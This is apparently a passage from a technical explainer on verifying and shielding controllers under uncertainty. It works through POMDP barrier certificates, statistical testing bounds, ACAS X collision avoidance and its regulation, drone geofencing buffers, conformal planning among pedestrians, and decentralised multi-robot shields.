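For the drone, let r be the probability of cell 4 divided by the probability of cell 3. It starts at 1/9. A reading of "3" divides r by four, and a reading of "4" multiplies it by four. For the controller that gives up, B can be r − 1/9 in node A and r − 1/36 in node B. If r is at most 1/9 in node A, a reading of "3" moves the controller to node B with r at most 1/36. From there, a reading of "4" returns it to node A with r at most 1/9, while another "3" lowers r to at most 1/144 and the drone goes forward. The risk of that move is therefore at most 0.7%.

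This proof covers any number of readings and every starting belief that gives cell 4 a probability of at most 10%. It fails for the controller that never gives up, because a reading of "4" in node A raises r to 4/9 and the drone keeps hovering.

Cubuktepe and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Ahmadi and colleagues that verifies uncertain POMDPs by sum-of-squares optimisation. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative, so a computer can search for a certificate, a polynomial B with the required properties. The search requires much more computation as the number of states grows, because a general polynomial of degree 4 over beliefs has 8,855 coefficients for 20 states and 4.4 million for 100. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, because a more complicated certificate may exist.

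Vahs and colleagues describe related work that also uses certificates to bound the reachable beliefs. They note that this work focuses on verifying systems, whereas their own belief barriers produce the controls.

### Testing instead of proving

An operator can also run the policy many times and count the violations. If each run has a risk p and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

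p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This formula produced the earlier table of bounds, in which 300 tries without a violation gave a bound of 1%. With one violation the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The test needs no model, works on a neural network or a real robot, and doesn't get harder as the number of states grows.

However, as with single moves, confirming a low risk takes many runs. The drone that gives up has a 24% chance of completing 300 flights without a violation, whereas the model checker finds its exact risk by solving a few equations. The operator would need about three million runs without a violation to show that a risk is below one in a million. Hudák and colleagues evaluated each network on at least 512 simulated runs, and even 512 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%.

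The bound also assumes that the operator chooses the number of runs in advance and doesn't change the policy during the test. Suppose a team runs 300 flights, adjusts the policy after any violation and starts again. If the adjustments leave the risk at 1%, each test has about a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, and the chance that at least one of ten tests does so is about 40%. The runs may also not be independent, for example if all 300 flights take place on the same calm day.

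### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a POMDP applies to the real drone only if the model is right. The 0.48% risk is for still air. If each move had a 1% chance of a gust pushing the drone one cell outward, the true risk would be about 1.5%. Intervals on the probabilities would not help if the model left out the gust. Cubuktepe and colleagues, for example, assume that every transition is either possible under all the probabilities considered or impossible under all of them.

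A sensor fault can have a similar effect. Suppose the sensor sticks at "3" throughout one flight in 20. On those flights the drone always goes forward after two readings, with a 10% risk, which roughly doubles the overall risk to 0.95%. A designer who anticipates the fault can add "sensor stuck" to the state and repeat the check, but model checking can't reveal that this state is missing.

The forbidden set can also be wrong. If the real boundary lies between cells 3 and 4 but the map puts it between cells 4 and 5, the drone is outside it on about 79% of flights. The model checker still computes a risk of 0.48%, because its equations use the boundary on the map. Test flights would not expose the mistake if the operator used the same map to count violations.

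## Collision avoidance and geofencing in practice

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system in case pilots and air traffic control both miss a conflict. For decades this has been TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if they come too close. Its designers wrote the rules by hand and assumed that pilots would obey its instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, while the other pilot descended as TCAS had instructed. TCAS didn't reverse its advice, and the aircraft collided.

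### The decision table in ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces TCAS's rules with a Markov decision process. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a model with up to 10 million states representing the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. The actions are staying silent or issuing an advisory, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The model penalizes near-collisions heavily and advisories lightly, with further penalties for reversing or strengthening earlier advice.

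A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and stores the expected cost of every action in every state. This takes about ten minutes and produces a table of about 300 MB. The model includes pilots who respond late.

In flight, ACAS X updates a probability distribution over the current state once a second and uses it to look up the costs. The standard way to combine them, known as QMDP, weights each table entry by the probability of its state:

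C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a).

Suppose an aircraft is at nearly the same altitude as an intruder, and the penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an advisory. These values are invented for illustration.

| Action | Cost if above the intruder | Cost if below | Average, 80% sure of being above | Average, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.070 | 0.025 |
| Descend | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
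| No advisory | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At 80% the system issues no advice for another second, and at 95% it issues an instruction to climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in their optimised logic, which surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are almost level, waiting to see which ends up higher keeps the system from issuing advice it would later have to reverse.

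A known weakness of QMDP is that its table assumes the state will be visible from the next second on. The averages therefore overstate the value of waiting and leave out any benefit an action has from improving the position estimate. This matters less for an aircraft, which gets new readings every second whatever it does, than for a robot that has to bump into walls to find out where it is.

### One cost for collisions and alerts

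ACAS X puts collisions and alerts into a single cost function and has no separate limit on collision risk. With the costs in the example, an advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the cost of an advisory would raise that threshold to two percentage points, so the system would allow more risk before issuing one. ConstrainedZero's aircraft benchmark, by contrast, sets the limit on failure probability separately from the reward.

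The designers had good reason to count alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no collision risk, and in denser airspace TCAS would alert too often to be useful. The designers also had safety targets, but these were not part of the optimisation. In effect, engineers did the job of the Lagrange multiplier in constrained learning by simulating each version, comparing it with the targets and adjusting it, six times in all.

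In these simulations, an aircraft with TCAS had 9.0% of the near-collision risk of an aircraft with no system. With ACAS X the figure was 4.8%, about 47% less than with TCAS, and there were 40% fewer alerts. (The article gives the safety improvement as 54% in one place, but 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains.) ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued over a third more advisories than TCAS, because the model behind the table didn't include such approaches.

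### What the proofs cover

Checking the whole ACAS X table directly is infeasible. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the table defines 29 million regions between grid points in five dimensions, which leads to at least half a trillion cases. For each advisory, researchers instead prove from which positions a pilot can safely follow it.

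A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose two level aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Under the standard assumptions, the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft reaches the required rate 3.1 seconds later, after climbing 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to climb the rest of the 100 feet. So the advisory is safe if at least 10.6 seconds remain before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and the other aircraft stays level.

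Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, derived such regions for an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An exhaustive comparison with the score table confirmed that parts of the table were safe, but also found counterexamples, where the table's advice fell outside the proven regions. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, present the verified conditions used in an independent safety evaluation of the final version, Run 15.

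In the example, 10.6 seconds would not be enough if the intruder also began to climb. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may also manoeuvre, either by mistake or because its pilot misreads the situation. They prove that from certain positions the first aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision. The proof limits how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. It shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the table selects it. It also uses the aircraft's true positions, so it doesn't cover errors in the estimated state.

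### ACAS X in 2026

ACAS X is now a family of systems, and MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners (Xa), helicopters (Xr), and large and small unmanned aircraft (Xu and sXu). The page describes the family as using machine learning, but the table in Kochenderfer and colleagues' design is produced by planning with a known model, not by trial and error.

Since 10 March 2025, EU law has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to the current version of TCAS on aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers or weighing over 5.7 tonnes, according to FlightGlobal's *European legislation clears aircraft to fly with ACAS Xa collision-avoidance systems*. The US FAA also permits ACAS X but doesn't require it.

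Pressure to require ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. In 2026 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and require existing ones to be retrofitted. The Air Current describes the FAA's response as noncommittal. The ALERT Act, which has passed the House, would set up a committee to make recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa. The NTSB considers this approach too weak. On 17 November 2026, leaders of both chambers' transport committees agreed in principle to require receivers that show pilots nearby traffic, but AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* mentions no agreement on ACAS X.

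ACAS Xa on the airliner probably would not have prevented the Washington collision. At low altitude, both ACAS Xa and TCAS suppress instructions to climb or descend, so neither would have given the airliner's crew such an instruction. The NTSB wants the FAA to study whether it can safely lower the altitudes below which these instructions are suppressed. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* describes a simulation in which a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter would have warned its crew of traffic 73 seconds before impact.

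### From a boundary on a map to an intervention

A geofence is a boundary that a drone must stay inside or outside. A geofence system stores the boundary, usually as a polygon with height limits, and repeatedly compares it with the drone's estimated position and speed. If the drone is about to cross it, the system warns the pilot or takes over.

Safeguard, which NASA developed for small drones, runs on hardware separate from the autopilot, so a fault in the autopilot can't disable it. It predicts when the drone will cross a geofence boundary, warns first, and can cut power to the motors if the drone keeps going. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes the general pattern, called run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks it and switches to a recovery function when the aircraft nears a limit. Only the monitor,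 the switch and the recovery function need the highest level of assurance.

This is close to a shield that replaces unsafe actions, except that engineers usually write the recovery function by hand. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a predefined fallback, such as braking or landing, in case a drone ends up outside its winning region.

Under EU rules, most drones don't have to stop by themselves before entering a restricted zone. The 2019 regulation on drone design requires classes C1 to C3 to have a "geo-awareness" function that accepts data on restricted zones and warns the pilot of a possible breach. It must also warn the pilot when the drone's positioning is too poor for the function to work. Class C6 drones, meant for flights beyond the pilot's sight, must have a means of staying within a programmed volume.

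In the United States, Part 107, the main rule for small commercial drones, makes the pilot responsible for staying out of restricted airspace and doesn't require a geofence. DJI, the largest manufacturer, used to block take-off in some US zones, but in January 2025 it replaced these blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

### How wide the buffer has to be

A drone can't stop instantly, so the system must act some distance before the boundary. If v is the speed towards the boundary, t the reaction delay, a the braking deceleration and e the largest position error, the drone needs a buffer of

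e + vt + v²/(2a).

The table assumes a position error of 3 m and braking at 4 m/s². An automatic system reacts in half a second, and a pilot who has to notice a warning takes three seconds.

| Speed (m/s) | Buffer, automatic (m) | Buffer, pilot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 21.1 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 63.0 | 113.0 |

At 10 m/s, the required buffer more than doubles if the pilot has to react instead of the automatic system. The buffer depends on ground speed, so a drone flying at 10 m/s through the air with a 5 m/s tailwind needs a 38.6 m buffer even with the automatic system, and more if the wind also weakens its braking.

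Cutting the motors requires a different calculation because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone takes about 3.2 seconds to fall from 50 m, and at 10 m/s it travels 32 m horizontally in that time. With the same position error and delay, the system must cut power 40 m before the boundary, twice the distance needed for braking. If the drone brakes first, it must start even earlier, or the cut-off will trigger while it is still braking.

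The braking figure comes from a model of the drone, which may be wrong. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) measure the error instead. They run planned routes on the real system, record the largest distance between the planned and actual path for each planning problem, and use conformal prediction to set a margin. With 99 recorded problems and a 5% failure limit, the margin is the 95th smallest of these 99 distances. The planner then shrinks both the free space and the goal region by this margin.

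As with the conformal shield, the guarantee holds only on average, so if one mission in 20 is windy, the drone could leave its fence on every windy mission. The method should also take the worst error over every route that solves the planning problem, but there are far too many, so in practice it checks only some.

### When satellite positioning fails

Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its accelerometers, but small errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² shifts the estimate by 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 22.5 m after 30, which is more than the 20.5 m buffer. The drone therefore has to land or stop while its estimate is still good. Hovering may not be enough, because the drone can't correct for wind drift it can't measure. A camera that tracks the ground can slow the growth of the error.

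When the positioning signal is missing, the system can detect the loss. Its belief about the drone's position then spreads out, and a safety filter based on that belief allows for the larger error. A falsified signal is more dangerous because the belief can stay narrow while its centre moves away from the true position. The software may show the drone well inside the fence when it has already left.

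Comparing the signal with the accelerometers reveals a sudden jump but may miss a slow drift. If a false signal shifts the estimated position with an acceleration of 0.02 m/s², which is smaller than the accelerometer error in the example, the estimate is 36 m off after a minute. Detecting this drift requires a second, independent source of position. A shield that tracks the belief doesn't help unless its model includes the possibility of a false signal, as with the stuck sensor in the previous section.

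### Planning among pedestrians

Unlike a geofence, pedestrians move. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner for a robot that crosses a crowd. The robot can observe where the pedestrians are but not where they will go, and it can locate itself only to within a block of four grid cells.

1. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position up to three steps ahead.
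2. The planner draws a circle around each prediction, with a radius based on the last 30 prediction errors.
3. It marks every cell that is too close to a circle as forbidden at that future step.
4. Working backwards from the third step, it finds the belief supports from which the robot can avoid all forbidden cells.
5. It runs a tree search that prunes any action leading outside these supports.

The shield is therefore new at every step, and it doesn't check actions beyond the third.

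In the paper's example, the radius is 0.74 cells for one step ahead and 1.33 for two. Adaptive conformal prediction chooses the ⌈31(1 − λ)⌉-th smallest of the 30 errors, and after each step it changes λ by

λ ← λ + 0.0008 (0.05 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded its radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.0495, the formula selects the 30th smallest error, which is the largest. It would take about 375 steps without a miss before the formula selected the second largest instead. At these settings the method adapts mainly because the window of 30 errors moves, and the correction to λ has little effect on a short run.

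Sheng and colleagues tested the planner on recorded paths of real pedestrians from three datasets. The robot was supposed to stay at least half a cell away from everyone at least 95% of the time. The table gives averages over 100 runs with the largest crowd from each dataset.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Safe time, no shield | Safe time, shield without circles | Safe time, full method | Closest approach, full method (cells) |
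|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 0.42 |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 0.25 |

The full method met the target in these tests and in the six with smaller crowds. It added only 0.07 seconds of computing per step, but in the GC crowd of 200 the robot took 74 seconds to cross instead of 40.

The last column shows that the 95% target is weak. In the GC crowd, the robot met it even though its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged half the required distance, so breaches must have been common. The guarantee limits the average share of time the robot spends too close, so a robot can satisfy it while brushing past one person on every trip.

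The theorem also assumes that the particles represent the belief almost perfectly. The pedestrians followed recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the robot. A real crowd might make way for it or move in ways that weren't in the prediction network's training data.

### Several robots that cannot communicate

The designer did not control the pedestrians in these tests, but in a warehouse, a designer may control all the robots and can give each one a shield. A single central shield checks their actions jointly, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of robots. With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the space into areas with one shield each. When a robot crosses into another area, that area's shield takes over. In the paper's running example, a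 shield replaces an unsafe action with staying in place.

These shields still require the next actions of several robots as input. Aircraft share this information by exchanging messages. If two aircraft with TCAS choose incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number must reverse its manoeuvre. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis designed shields for agents that can't send messages. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) summarises the approach.

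Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a free cell. Either can enter it safely alone, but they collide if both do. A decentralised shield gives each robot its own set of allowed actions, chosen so that every combination is safe. It could allow the first robot to enter or wait, and the second only to wait. This rules out one safe combination, in which the second robot enters while the first waits, but neither robot has to know what the other chooses.

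The problem is harder when each robot sees only part of the scene. The robot must then have the same allowed actions in all states that look the same to it. The designers give these conditions to a logical solver, as Junges and colleagues did to find winning regions. In outline, let x(i, o, a) be true if robot i may take action a after observation o. For every state s and every pair of actions (a₁, a₂) that is unsafe there, the solver must satisfy

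not x(1, o₁(s), a₁) or not x(2, o₂(s), a₂),

where o₁(s) and o₂(s) are what the two robots observe in s. Each robot must also have at least one allowed action after every observation.

If the robots at the free cell can't see each other, the second one can never enter, even when it is alone, because its observation is the same whether or not the other robot is there. Some memory of past observations can help. In the Flashlight task, a robot normally sees one cell around it but can briefly extend its view to five. If it sees another robot five cells away and each can move one cell per step, they could be three cells apart after one step and adjacent after two. The shield can therefore be permissive for one step but must then become cautious.

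More memory makes the shield slower to compute. No algorithm can determine in every case whether local observations are enough to guarantee safety without communication, so a search with limited memory may fail even though a solution exists.

In grid worlds where the robots saw the full state, the shields prevented every collision, while unshielded robots collided thousands of times in training. The 2024 version also prevented violations in tasks with partial observations. Both versions need a model of the environment, and they protect the robots only if every robot obeys its shield. The researchers are now trying to learn the model from interaction, which means allowing some violations during training. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the same problem.

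### How much has run on real vehicles

ACAS X has come closest to everyday use. Engineers tested it on over 100,000 recorded aircraft encounters, planned flight tests and obtained regulators' approval. But it advises a pilot instead of steering the aircraft, and its policy comes from planning with a model that experts built and tuned.

Most of the evidence on policies that learn under a separate safety constraint comes from simulation. Sheng and colleagues used real pedestrian paths but a simulated robot, and left tests on real robots to future work. The decentralised shields were tested in grid worlds, as were the belief-support shields of Carr and colleagues. The TaxiNet tests used error rates from a real vision network but did not control a real aircraft.

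The hardware tests from 2025 and 2026 took place in laboratories. Kim and colleagues' learned filter controlled a robot arm. Vahs and colleagues combined a learned information controller with a hand-designed safety filter on a floating robot, which is closer to a vehicle than the arm is. The floating robot completed three runs safely, but even if those runs were independent and typical, its failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Vahs and colleagues' earlier quadrotor made 20 flights without a collision, which gives an upper limit of 14% by the same calculation, but its controller involved no learning.
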